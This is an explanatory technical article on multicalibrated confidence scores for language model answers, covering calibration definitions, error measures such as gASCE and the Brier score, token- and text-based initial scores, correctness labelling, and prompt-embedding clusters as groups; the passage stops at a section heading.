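# Multicalibrated confidence scores for language model answers: methods, measured gains and limits

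## What a multicalibrated confidence score promises

A multicalibrated confidence score estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct, and it agrees with observed accuracy within many overlapping kinds of question as well as on average. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when what they write is false, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. A provider can use the scores to colour doubtful answers, attach warnings to them or withhold them. How well this works depends on how well the score applies to the individual answer.

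Multicalibration comes from research on algorithmic fairness. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) extended it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### A probability that data cannot reveal

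Each pair x consists of a prompt and a model's answer to it. A label Y records whether the answer counts as correct (Y = 1) or as a hallucination (Y = 0), and a function f gives the pair a score f(x) between 0 and 1. Detommaso and colleagues leave the criterion of correctness open. The user supplies a modest set of labelled answers, called the calibration set, and the score estimates the probability that Y = 1 under the rule used to label those answers.

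The natural target would be the true probability of correctness for each single pair:

f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every x.

The probability that a particular answer is correct may not mean much. Once the prompt and the answer are fixed, the answer is either right or wrong, so the probability may simply be 0 or 1. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In one, rain has a probability of 1/2 every day. In the other, God picked half of the days at random before the start of time, gave them a probability of 1 and gave the rest 0. Records of rain look the same in both worlds, so a forecaster could not use them to work out which world is real, however many there were.

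Even with the conceptual worry set aside, estimating a probability requires seeing the same case repeatedly, and a long prompt with its answer rarely occurs twice word for word. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied procedures that output an interval for the probability of a yes-or-no label and keep their stated coverage with no assumptions about the data. Barber proved that when no case ever recurs exactly, every such interval must also cover the label itself, 0 or 1, at the stated rate. So if the true probability is 0.5 in every case, the interval has to extend to 0 and to 1 much of the time, and its expected length stays above a fixed minimum however large the sample. Some prompts do recur, so the theorem is an idealisation here, though probably a close one for long prompts.

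Data reveal averages over collections of cases, so the choice of collection matters. A question about the capital of Vermont is a geography question, a short question and a question about the United States, and a model's accuracy may differ in each of those classes. One event belongs to many classes, and they can give it different probabilities. Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. Roth and colleagues present multicalibration as a way to avoid choosing a single class, because it requires the model to agree with the data on a whole list of them.

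### Plain calibration and what it averages away

Plain calibration, or marginal calibration, is a much weaker demand. It pools all the answers that share a score and compares that score with their accuracy:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every score p that occurs.

Anyone with a reasonable number of labelled answers can test this in practice by grouping the scores into narrow bands. The true probabilities would pass the test, but so would many scores that are far from them.

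Suppose that 1,000 answers have a score of 0.80. Half of them name the capitals of US states, and 475 of these 500 (95%) are correct. The other half give citations to the academic literature, and 325 of these 500 (65%) are correct. In total, 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is 15 points too low for the capitals and 15 points too high for the citations. Someone who used the score to check every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right would check none of the citations, even though each has only a 65% chance. Detommaso and colleagues use these two topics, without numbers, to argue that plain calibration is too weak for language models, because people use one model for tasks on which its accuracy varies enormously.

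Scores used in practice have the same defect. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They scored each answer by its consistency with further answers to the same question. Across all the answers, accuracy was close to the score. When the researchers split the people by nationality, the match remained satisfactory for Americans and the French but was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

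### Groups, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A group is a set of prompt and answer pairs that share a yes-or-no property. The function g(x) equals 1 for pairs in the group and 0 for the rest. Any property can define a group if it can be checked for a new answer before anyone knows whether that answer is correct. Groups may overlap. For example, the same pair can belong to a group for mathematics questions and a group for questions that require high-school knowledge, so the correction algorithms cannot simply treat each group in isolation.

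Multiaccuracy, or group-conditional unbiasedness, requires the average score to equal the average accuracy in every group on the list:

E[Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1] = 0 for every group g.

With capitals and citations on the list, this condition rules out the blanket score of 0.80. But errors can still cancel inside a group. Suppose 100 citations have a score of 0.90, another 100 have a score of 0.40, and 65 in each hundred are correct. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the score is multiaccurate for this group. Yet a citation scored 0.90 is no more likely to be right than one scored 0.40, and the first score is 25 points too high and the second 25 points too low. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, in which everyone in a group has a true chance of 1/2 and the predictor assigns 1 to half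 of them and 0 to the other half.

Multicalibration applies the test for plain calibration separately inside every group:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, g(X) = 1) = p for every group g and every score p that occurs in it.

Multicalibration is the strongest of the three conditions. Averaging it over the score levels in each group gives multiaccuracy, and it reduces to plain calibration when the only group contains all the answers. In the running example, a score of 0.95 for capitals and 0.65 for citations is multicalibrated.

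The guarantee covers only the groups over which the score was multicalibrated. Fedorova and colleagues studied a score for answers by the open model Qwen3-8B that they had already multicalibrated over topics. Among held-out answers on computer security with corrected scores between 0.70 and 0.80, the mean score was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. They then split these answers by reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the model writes before its final answer. Answers whose traces included several plausible candidates were 50.0% accurate at a mean score of 75.6%, while the remaining 53 were 90.6% accurate at a mean score of 76.4%. The first group had only about 34 answers, a count inferred from the percentages. The 40-point gap is still hard to attribute to chance, but its size may not be typical because the group was small and they chose this case as an illustration.

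If the groups were made so fine that every possible pair had its own, a multicalibrated score would have to equal the single-case probability, which cannot be learned. Roth and colleagues note that, for any list of groups the data can support, there can be several multicalibrated models that disagree substantially about individual cases. Their remedy applies when two models disagree substantially on a large share of cases. Those cases contain a large class on which the models' predicted averages also differ. Measuring the actual average in that class shows that at least one model is wrong, and correcting that model lowers its squared error. Repeating this step brings the two models to near agreement on almost all cases, though both may still be inaccurate.

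### Measuring the error

Since exact equality is too much to expect from finite data, the definition needs a measure of how far a score falls short. The group average squared calibration error (gASCE) takes the squared gap between score and accuracy at each score level v in a group, and weights each level by its share of the group's answers:

gASCE(f, g) = Σᵥ P(f(X) = v | g(X) = 1) · (v − E[Y | f(X) = v, g(X) = 1])².

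The same quantity over all answers is the average squared calibration error (ASCE). The blanket score of 0.80 has an ASCE of 0, but its gASCE is 0.15² = 0.0225 for both capitals and citations. For the 200 citations with scores of 0.90 and 0.40, the gASCE is 0.25² = 0.0625.

Detommaso and colleagues call a score α-approximately multicalibrated if, for every group,

gASCE(f, g) < α / P(g(X) = 1).

The division makes the tolerance looser for small groups. With α = 0.001, a group that holds half of all answers can have a gASCE of up to 0.002, a typical gap of about 4.5 points. A group with 1% of the answers can have a gASCE of up to 0.1, a typical gap of about 32 points. A claim of approximate multicalibration may therefore guarantee very little for rare topics. The original definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead bounds the gap at each score level for all but a small fraction of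 each group, and their learning guarantees apply to groups above a minimum size.

The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together. It is the mean squared difference between score and label, so lower is better:

Brier(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²].

Its connection with calibration is visible at a single score level. If answers with the score p are correct at the rate q, their mean squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is the squared calibration gap, and q(1 − q) is the variance of the labels at that level. Averaging over all levels gives

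Brier(f) = ASCE(f) + E[Var(Y | f(X))].

Suppose the 1,000 answers about capitals and citations are all the answers there are. The base rate of correctness is 80%, so a constant score of 0.80 has no calibration error. But it is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it is the same for every answer. Its Brier score, 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, equals the variance in correctness, none of which the score explains.

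| Score | ASCE | Remaining variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.85 for capitals, 0.55 for citations | 0.0100 | 0.1375 | 0.1475 |
| 0.95 for capitals, 0.65 for citations | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |

The scores of 0.85 and 0.55 are both 10 points too low, but their Brier score is better than that of the perfectly calibrated constant because they separate the topics. An improvement in Brier score therefore does not prove that calibration has improved.

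Better information would remove part of the remaining variance. *Beyond calibration* (2022) sets out a decomposition by Kull and Flach that isolates this part as the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among answers with the same score. If every capital has a 95% chance of being right and every citation 65%, then 0.0225 of the constant score's 0.16 is grouping loss and 0.1375 is irreducible. Multicalibration over the two topics removes exactly that 0.0225. For Mistral-7B's birth dates, Chen and colleagues estimated a Brier score of 0.1143, a calibration loss of 0.0134 and a grouping loss of at least 0.0021. That grouping loss is small given how badly the scores fitted some nationalities, but it is a lower bound and an average over all the questions. Computing a gASCE for each nationality would avoid averaging the error across nationalities.

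Multicalibration doesn't help if the groups are unrelated to correctness. If the prompts are grouped by whether they contain an even number of letters, the constant score 0.80 will very likely be multicalibrated, or close to it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly point out that giving all the people in a group the group's average is perfectly calibrated for that group but hurts those whose chances are better than average.

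### From people to prompts

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues invented multicalibration to address that concern. They had in mind cases such as a lender whose algorithm assigns the same low probability of repayment to everyone in a poor community, including those who would repay. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed the weaker condition into a practical correction method and tested it on income prediction, a partly synthetic medical task and photographs of faces. Their corrections improved accuracy for minority groups even when the algorithm had no direct record of group membership, as long as other features correlated with it.

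Applications of multicalibration have traditionally used tabular data, in which each row is a person and columns such as sex or race define the groups. Prompts have no such columns, so a person or program must first work out, for example, whether a prompt asks for a citation, is ambiguous or needs specialist knowledge. Chen and colleagues could group their questions by nationality because they had built them from YAGO, a knowledge base that lists facts about each person, but chatbot users do not supply such facts with their questions. Detommaso and colleagues saw the lack of explicit features as a key obstacle to using multicalibration on language models. They created features by clustering numerical representations of the prompts and by having a language model answer questions about each prompt.

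## The starting score and the correctness labels

Multicalibration corrects an existing confidence score, called the initial score. The corrected score can use only the information in the initial score and the groups. Detommaso and colleagues tested their corrections on three initial scores from earlier research, none of which has a calibration guarantee.

### Scores from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. All three scores use these probabilities.

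For the True/False softmax score, a model receives a question with a proposed answer and must reply with either True or False. The score is the share of True in the probability of the two words:

f(x) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)).

If True has a probability of 0.60 and False 0.20, the score is 0.75, and the 0.20 on all other tokens is ignored. Fedorova and colleagues also used this score. In a separate call, they gave Qwen3-8B the question, any answer options and its own extracted answer. They read the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, counted a word outside those 20 as zero and treated the score as missing if neither word appeared. If only True is among the 20, the score is therefore exactly 1, even though False has a small probability.

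Inverse perplexity measures how probable the answer's own tokens were. For an answer with n tokens t₁, …, tₙ,

f(x) = exp( (1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ).

The starting score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6. The plain product, 0.216, would penalise long answers, which the mean avoids. But the score still measures how likely the wording was, so a correct answer in unusual words can get a low score.

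The score also depends on the text in front of the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and their labels fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probabilities, using five open models and four datasets. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, so a correction fitted under one prompt would be badly wrong under the other. The order of the answers also changed. The AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one, rose from 0.568 to 0.757, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling the scores could not have produced that rise, because it doesn't change their order.

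The multiple-choice softmax score applies when there is a list of options A₁, …, A_K. It takes the probability of each option as the next token and reports the largest share:

f(x) = maxₖ p(Aₖ) / Σⱼ p(Aⱼ).

If the four answer options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, dividing the largest by their sum gives a score of 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. With four options, this score cannot fall below 0.25, even when the model's answers are right less than 25% of the time.

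### Scores from text alone

A company that runs its own model can read all these probabilities, but a developer who uses a closed model through an API may not be able to. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, could not compute token-based scores for GPT-3.5 because their access did not include the probabilities. Some APIs return them only for the most likely tokens, which can be enough for a True/False score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) computes one from the top 20 tokens.

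Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, avoids the problem by asking the model for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a second prompt that contains the question and the model's full response and asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, which is then divided by 100. Kim and Kang instead asked for the answer and its probability in one reply. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid that needs token probabilities again. The model has begun to write a decimal number, "0.", and the score averages over the ten digits d that could come next:

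f(x) = Σ_d P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05).

The added 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its interval, so a 7 stands for 0.75.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Bouchard and Chauhan give the simplest version, the share of m further answers ỹ₁, …, ỹₘ that match the original answer y exactly:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[y = ỹⱼ].

Exact matching treats "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as a disagreement. A softer version uses a second model to estimate the probability pⱼ that two answers contradict each other, and averages 1 − pⱼ. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes. A model that repeats the same misconception every time gets a score of 1.

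| Initial score | Token probabilities needed | Extra model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| True/False softmax | For the words True and False | One |
| Inverse perplexity | For every token of the answer | None, if recorded during writing |
| Multiple-choice softmax | For every option | None, if the model replies with the option directly |
| Stated confidence | None | None or one |
| Agreement between samples | None | One per further sample |

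*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Which score performs better can also depend on the prompt used to obtain the token score. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than that of the token score read after a bare question but lower than that of the token score read after the original prompt.

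Bouchard and Chauhan compared agreement, token probabilities and written verdicts on six question sets, with 15 further samples per question. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best agreement score for Gemini 1.0 Pro had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best verdict from a language model reached only 0.51. But those verdicts had just three values (correct, incorrect and unsure), which made them much coarser than a True/False softmax score. Both models in the study are also now old, and the ranking of the scores varied a lot between question sets.

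### What counts as correct

For multiple-choice questions, the answer key determines the correctness label. Fedorova and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to end each response with a set phrase naming its choice, then extracted the letter and compared it with the key. They used MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

Labelling free-text answers as correct or incorrect requires a rule for matching them to known answers. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists correct answers but no wrong ones. Detommaso and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each question and labelled them by their word overlap with the listed answers, but did not state how much overlap counted as correct. Fedorova and colleagues used TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions, and required an exact match with a listed answer or an accepted alias.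 They first normalised the text, which usually removes differences in capital letters and punctuation.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the key lists George Eliot. "Mary Ann Evans" is correct, since that was Eliot's real name, but it fails an exact match unless it is among the listed aliases. "George Eliot, the novelist" also fails an exact match. It passes the containment rule that Kim and Kang used by default, which accepts an answer if either text contains the other, but so does the wrong answer "certainly not George Eliot". A lenient overlap rule could accept "George Orwell" because it shares half its words with the key.

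The choice of labelling method can have a large effect on measured accuracy. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) labelled the same answers to 790 questions in two ways. Word overlap marked 25.9% as correct, while a small language model acting as judge marked 54.6%. Part of the difference is due to the 36.5% of answers that the overlap rule labelled ambiguous. It marked about 41% of the rest as correct.

Human labels are the usual standard for such rules, but they are rare. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Only six used human labels, while 26 used a language model as judge and 19 used word overlap. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 checked them against human labels. They also had people label answers from four open models. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, language-model judges came close to the human labels, but exact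 match did badly. ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, did well with a threshold of 0.1 but only moderately with 0.3. Exact match depends heavily on how researchers extract and normalise answers, so its poor result may not carry over to the labels of Fedorova and colleagues.

People don't always agree either. Two annotators had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that a language-model judge may also change its verdict on the same answer when run again. Fedorova and colleagues suggest such judges for users who lack labels, but advise caution because a judge's assessments of reliability may differ from people's.

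### How labelling errors enter the score

A correction algorithm sees only the labels, so their errors become part of its target. Let q be the true accuracy of some set of answers, s the share of correct answers that the rule accepts and u the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The share of answers labelled correct is then

r = s·q + u·(1 − q),

and a calibrated score converges on r instead of q.

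Multicalibration makes labelling errors a bigger problem when the labelling rule's error rate differs between groups. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions about dates and 80% of questions about people. The rule accepts no wrong answers, but it accepts 95% of the correct dates and only 70% of the correct names, because people have many aliases. The labels then show accuracies of 76% and 56%. A score that is multicalibrated over the two groups will be 20 points lower on average for people, although the answers are equally reliable. Its gASCE, the calibration error within a group, is zero for both because the test uses the same labels. Detecting the mistake would require a better labelling rule or a sample of human labels.

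Labelling errors can also lead researchers to choose the wrong initial score. Ilia and Aziz compared seven scores for Llama 8B on ambiguous questions. A True/False score best separated correct from wrong answers when people supplied the labels, but its average rank fell to 6.4 under the worst automated labels. Across their experiments, such errors tended to lower the rankings of the most informative scores the most. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the opposite effect for perplexity, which looked much better under word-overlap labels. Perplexity's AUROC for a Mistral model on one question set fell by 45.9% when a language-model judge supplied the labels instead. The 2024 results for inverse perplexity on TriviaQA use word-overlap labels, so they deserve some suspicion.

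### Choosing a score or choosing a correction

Detommaso and colleagues ran every correction on all three of their initial scores. Two of the corrections are enough for a comparison here. Linear scaling (LS) is a form of plain calibration that fits a straight line to the log-odds of the score, and iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB) is their improved multicalibration algorithm. These are the Brier scores on MMLU, averaged over four language models:

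| Correction | True/False | Inverse perplexity | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3045 | 0.2746 | 0.2476 |
| LS | 0.2281 | 0.2230 | 0.2076 |
| IGLB | 0.2254 | 0.2183 | 0.2068 |

Replacing LS with IGLB lowers the Brier score by at most 0.0047. Keeping LS and replacing the True/False score with the multiple-choice score lowers it by 0.0205, more than four times as much. LS on the multiple-choice score also gives a lower Brier score than multicalibration on either of the other scores. No score was best everywhere, however. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, inverse perplexity did best under LS, with a Brier score of 0.1898, against 0.2036 for True/False and 0.2041 for multiple-choice.

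The comparison has a serious weakness because the table's columns do not describe the same answers. Each question came with several candidate answers, and the researchers kept the one with the highest initial score, so different scores can pick different answers. This alone could account for the gap. Suppose one score picks answers that are right 50% of the time and another picks answers that are right 65% of the time. Constant confidences of 0.50 and 0.65 would then have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.2275. That difference of 0.0225 is larger than the one in the table, although neither constant distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The MMLU figures show that the initial score matters a great deal to the complete system, which both picks an answer and rates it, but not that the multiple-choice score is better at rating a given answer.

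Fedorova and colleagues avoided this problem by generating one answer per question before scoring it, though they tested only the True/False score. Qwen3-8B answered 83.28% of the held-out MMLU questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.8328 would have a Brier score of about 0.139. The raw True/False score did much worse, at 0.233. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of similar scores, brought it down to 0.137, with a reported uncertainty of 0.004. After plain calibration, the True/False score was hardly more useful than the model's overall accuracy, so almost any further improvement on MMLU had to come from the groups. The True/False score carried more information on TriviaQA, where its Brier score after binning was 0.209, compared with about 0.236 for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

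## Groups from clusters of prompt embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder computes from a text. The encoder is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so questions about chemistry, for example, tend to be nearby points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Clustering these points groups the questions without anyone having to label them by topic. Assigning a new question to its groups takes one pass through the encoder and some arithmetic, which is less computation than asking a language model about the question.

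### From a question to its groups

Detommaso and colleagues computed their embeddings with an encoder called UAE-Large-V1. They reduced them to 20 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. To these 20 numbers they added the initial score of the model's most likely answer, and they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the result. A Gaussian mixture treats the points as draws from K bell-shaped clouds. If cloud k has the weight πₖ and the density pₖ, the density of all the points is

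p(z) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(z),

and the probability that cloud k produced the point z, called the posterior, is

rₖ(z) = πₖ pₖ(z) / p(z).

Extra clouds improve the fit to the sample even when they describe nothing real. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore charges for them. With n points, m parameters and a likelihood of L,

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L,

and the researchers kept the K with the lowest value. They also tried other encoders and two other ways of reducing the dimensions, and came to similar conclusions.

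Fedorova and colleagues used the same encoder but left out the score, and they built separate groups for each of their four question sets. They embedded each question together with any answer options, scaled the embeddings to the same length and reduced them to 20 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Their mixture had diagonal covariance matrices, so each cloud can stretch along the 20 axes but not at an angle to them. Each cloud has 41 parameters: 20 for its centre, 20 for its spread and one for its weight. In a sample of 5,000 questions, adding a cloud lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 175. The researchers tried every number of clouds from 2 to 60.

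Group membership is yes or no, but a posterior can take any value between 0 and 1. Fedorova and colleagues put a question in group k if its posterior for cloud k was at least the sample mean for that cloud. After a standard fit, this mean equals the weight πₖ, so the rule amounts to pₖ(z) ≥ p(z). A question therefore belongs to every group whose cloud it fits at least as well as it fits the whole question set.

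The thresholds are low enough that a question can join more than one group. With 39 clouds, they average 1/39, or 2.6%, so a question with a posterior of 90% for one cloud and 5% for another may well join both. Every question also joins at least one group. Its posteriors sum to 1 and so do the thresholds, so the posteriors cannot all be below their thresholds. This matters because a multicalibration algorithm cannot correct a score that belongs to no group.

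Fedorova and colleagues fitted the PCA, the mixture and the thresholds on a separate sample and then froze them, so the groups did not depend on the answers later used to fit and test the corrections. The procedure produced 39 groups for MMLU, 42 for MMLU-Pro, 27 for TriviaQA and 37 for PopQA. Three of the PopQA groups each held less than 1% of the calibration set, and the researchers left them out when measuring calibration by topic. On MMLU, 37.7% of the questions belonged to more than one group. The average was 1.52 groups per question overall and about 2.4 for those in more than one. The average group held 3.9% of the questions, or about 160 of the 4,126 in the held-out data.

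### Agreement with the MMLU subjects

MMLU comes with subject labels, which Fedorova and colleagues used to check the clusters. One cluster contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions. The researchers also assigned each question to its most probable cluster and found an adjusted mutual information of 0.614 between clusters and subjects, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Clusters that merge related subjects, as the chemistry cluster does, keep the value below 1 even when no question is misplaced.

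They also tested the overlapping groups. On average, a question's subject carried 0.1267 bits of information about whether the question belonged to a given group, compared with 0.0109 bits when they shuffled the subject labels. The p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. Membership in a group with 3.9% of the questions has an entropy of 0.24 bits, the most information the subject could carry about it, so the subjects account for roughly half of that entropy.

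The clusters are therefore real topics, at least on MMLU. But that doesn't make them useful for correcting scores.

### When a cluster helps

After plain calibration, clusters can improve a score only by reducing its grouping loss. Suppose that the clusters don't overlap and that cluster k holds a share wₖ of the answers with the score v, of which a share aₖ are correct. Replacing v with these accuracies lowers the mean squared error at that score by

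Σₖ wₖ (aₖ − v)².

The gain is zero if, among answers with score v, every cluster has accuracy v. Suppose a model is right on 60% of history questions, all scored 0.60, and on 90% of chemistry questions, all scored 0.90. The topic predicts correctness well, but the score already contains that information, so the clusters add nothing. Clusters improve the score only to the extent that they correlate with hallucination among answers with the same score. Detommaso and colleagues leave out this last condition, which makes their statement slightly too broad.

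Fedorova and colleagues prove a related condition for algorithms that repeatedly make the largest available correction. Adding groups to those over which such an algorithm already multicalibrates can lower the final Brier score only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing ones miss. One of their examples has three equally common cases with true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 and initial scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. One group contains the first and third cases, and another contains the second. The algorithm corrects 0.9 to 0 and then stops, because the opposite errors in the first group partly cancel, leaving a net error within a loose tolerance. With an additional group for the first case alone, the algorithm also raises that case's score to 1, and the final Brier score is 0.013 instead of 0.227.

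Adding a group can reveal new errors and still make the result worse. In another of their examples, the added group contains every case. The largest correction then gives all three cases the same score, and the algorithm stops because the remaining average errors are within the tolerance.

In practice, topic clusters do seem to reveal calibration errors. Detommaso and colleagues plotted the mean score against the accuracy for each cluster of MMLU answers by StableBeluga-13B, an older open model. The two were closer after multicalibration than after plain calibration.

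### Clustering on the score as well

Including the score when forming clusters, as Detommaso and colleagues did, can put answers on the same topic into different clusters. In the earlier example, the errors for citations scored 0.90 and 0.40 cancelled within the topic. If the score splits these citations into two clusters, the errors no longer cancel, so even a method that guarantees only multiaccuracy would correct both. Full multicalibration gains less from the split because it already treats the two score levels separately.

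Detommaso and colleagues relate their approach to blindspot discovery, which looks for sets of similar inputs on which a model makes systematic errors. Clusters in that field are meant to group inputs that have similar meanings and on which the model has similar accuracy.

The drawback is that the groups then depend on the model and on the choice of initial score. Replacing the True/False score with inverse perplexity would require new clusters. Clusters based only on the questions can be reused for any model, and a question's group is known before the model answers. A cluster of doubtful chemistry answers is also harder to describe than a cluster of chemistry questions. Neither study compared the two designs on the same data, so it is unclear whether including the score improves the results.

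### Names and justifications

The clusters don't come with names. To name them, Fedorova and colleagues looked for words that were more prominent in each cluster than in the others, read representative questions and chose names such as "computer security". The names appear only in their figures and don't affect which questions belong to a group or how the scores change.

This makes a corrected score hard to explain. A provider could tell a user that the model is right 60% of the time on "questions like this one" at this score, but the questions are grouped by their position in a 20-dimensional space. Detommaso and colleagues list easier interpretation as an advantage of having a language model annotate the questions instead.

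Clusters are also poorly suited to guaranteeing calibration on a particular topic. Fedorova and colleagues want topic groups to cover areas such as medicine, where the system's use requires calibration. But clustering doesn't ensure that any group will match what a doctor or a regulator means by medicine. A provider that needs this guarantee would have to define the group directly and could then add the clusters alongside it.

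### Disjoint cells

In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) divide the embedding space into non-overlapping cells. They embed the question and answer together as 768 numbers, using a small encoder, DistilBERT. A kd-tree then cuts the space in two along one coordinate, cuts each part along another, and so on. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ cells. At depth 0 there is only one cell, so the method reduces to plain calibration.

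Their simpler correction, QA binning, treats each cell as a separate problem. It runs histogram binning inside the cell, with about the same number of calibration answers in each bin. Cells with few answers give unreliable accuracies, so a second version first fits a regression to half of the calibration set:

log-odds of Y = 1: (B₀ + Uₛ) + (B₁ + Vₛ) · h.

Here h is the initial score and s is the cell. All cells share B₀ and B₁, while Uₛ and Vₛ adjust the line for each cell. The fit pulls these adjustments towards zero where data are scarce, so the line for a small cell relies more on data from the other cells. QA binning then runs on the other half of the calibration set, with the regression's predictions in place of the labels.

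Because every answer belongs to exactly one cell, each correction is final. No later step can disturb it, and the standard theory of histogram binning carries over. Suppose there are N calibration answers with correct labels and at least b of them in every bin. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between score and accuracy is then at most

ε = √( ln(2N / (bδ)) / (2(b − 1)) )

at every score level in every cell, whatever the distribution of the data. The cost in data is high. For 5,000 labelled answers, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 400 per bin to keep every gap within 10 points, which leaves room for 12 bins in all the cells together. At that rate, 39 cells with three bins each would take 46,800 labelled answers. With 50 answers per bin, a value that they suggest elsewhere, and δ = 0.1, the bound for 5,000 answers is a gap of 28 points. Labelling errors widen it further.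 If the labels can misstate the accuracy at a score level by 10 points, keeping the total gap within 15 points takes more than 1,000 answers per bin instead of about 250.

A score that is calibrated in each of several disjoint cells is also calibrated in any union of those cells, because at each score level it matches the accuracy in every cell. This guarantee does not extend to a group that contains only part of a cell. For example, a question about a medical regulation concerns both medicine and law, but a kd-tree has to put it in a single cell, which may match neither topic. Covering ten overlapping yes-or-no properties with disjoint cells could require one cell for every combination, or 1,024 cells, whereas multicalibration needs only the ten groups. Manggala and colleagues describe their work as a complement to multicalibration and suggest that the iterative algorithm of Detommaso and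 colleagues could extend it to overlapping groups.

They tested the method on five question sets with between 4,835 and 20,320 questions each. Mistral and Gemma, two open models, answered the questions and stated their confidence either as a number or in words. A third model, Llama 3.1, judged whether each answer agreed with the known one. The researchers used 20% of the data to build the tree, 60% to fit the corrections, 10% to tune them and 10% to test them, and repeated this with eight random splits. Their main measure is the average absolute gap between score and accuracy within the cells. These are the results on MMLU with confidence stated as a number:

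| Correction | Gap, Mistral | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Histogram binning | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Platt scaling | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| QA binning | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| QA binning after the regression | 0.149 | 0.151 |

The comparison favours QA binning because the measure uses the cells that QA binning corrects and the plain methods ignore. Manggala and colleagues accept that QA binning's lower error on this measure may not be surprising, but they stress how large the difference is.

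Some of that difference looks too large to be real. If a score is calibrated on average, its mean gap within cells cannot exceed 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 only when the cells separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Histogram binning had a gap of 0.486 for Gemma on SciQ, a set of science questions, with confidence stated in words. Cells that informative would have let QA binning score nearly all the correct answers close to 1 and nearly all the wrong ones close to 0. A second measure, the accuracy of answers above a confidence threshold, averaged as the threshold rises from 0 to 1, would then have been close to 1 for QA binning, but it was 0.357. A more plausible explanation would be very small test bins, in which chance produces large gaps, or a badly fitted baseline.

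The second measure depends on how high the scores reach as well as on how well they rank the answers. Platt scaling, which is similar to linear scaling, normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, yet it lowered the result from 0.255 to 0.126 for Mistral on MMLU with confidence stated as a number. The 0.306 that QA binning achieved after the regression may therefore partly reflect higher scores.

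## Groups from a language model's annotations

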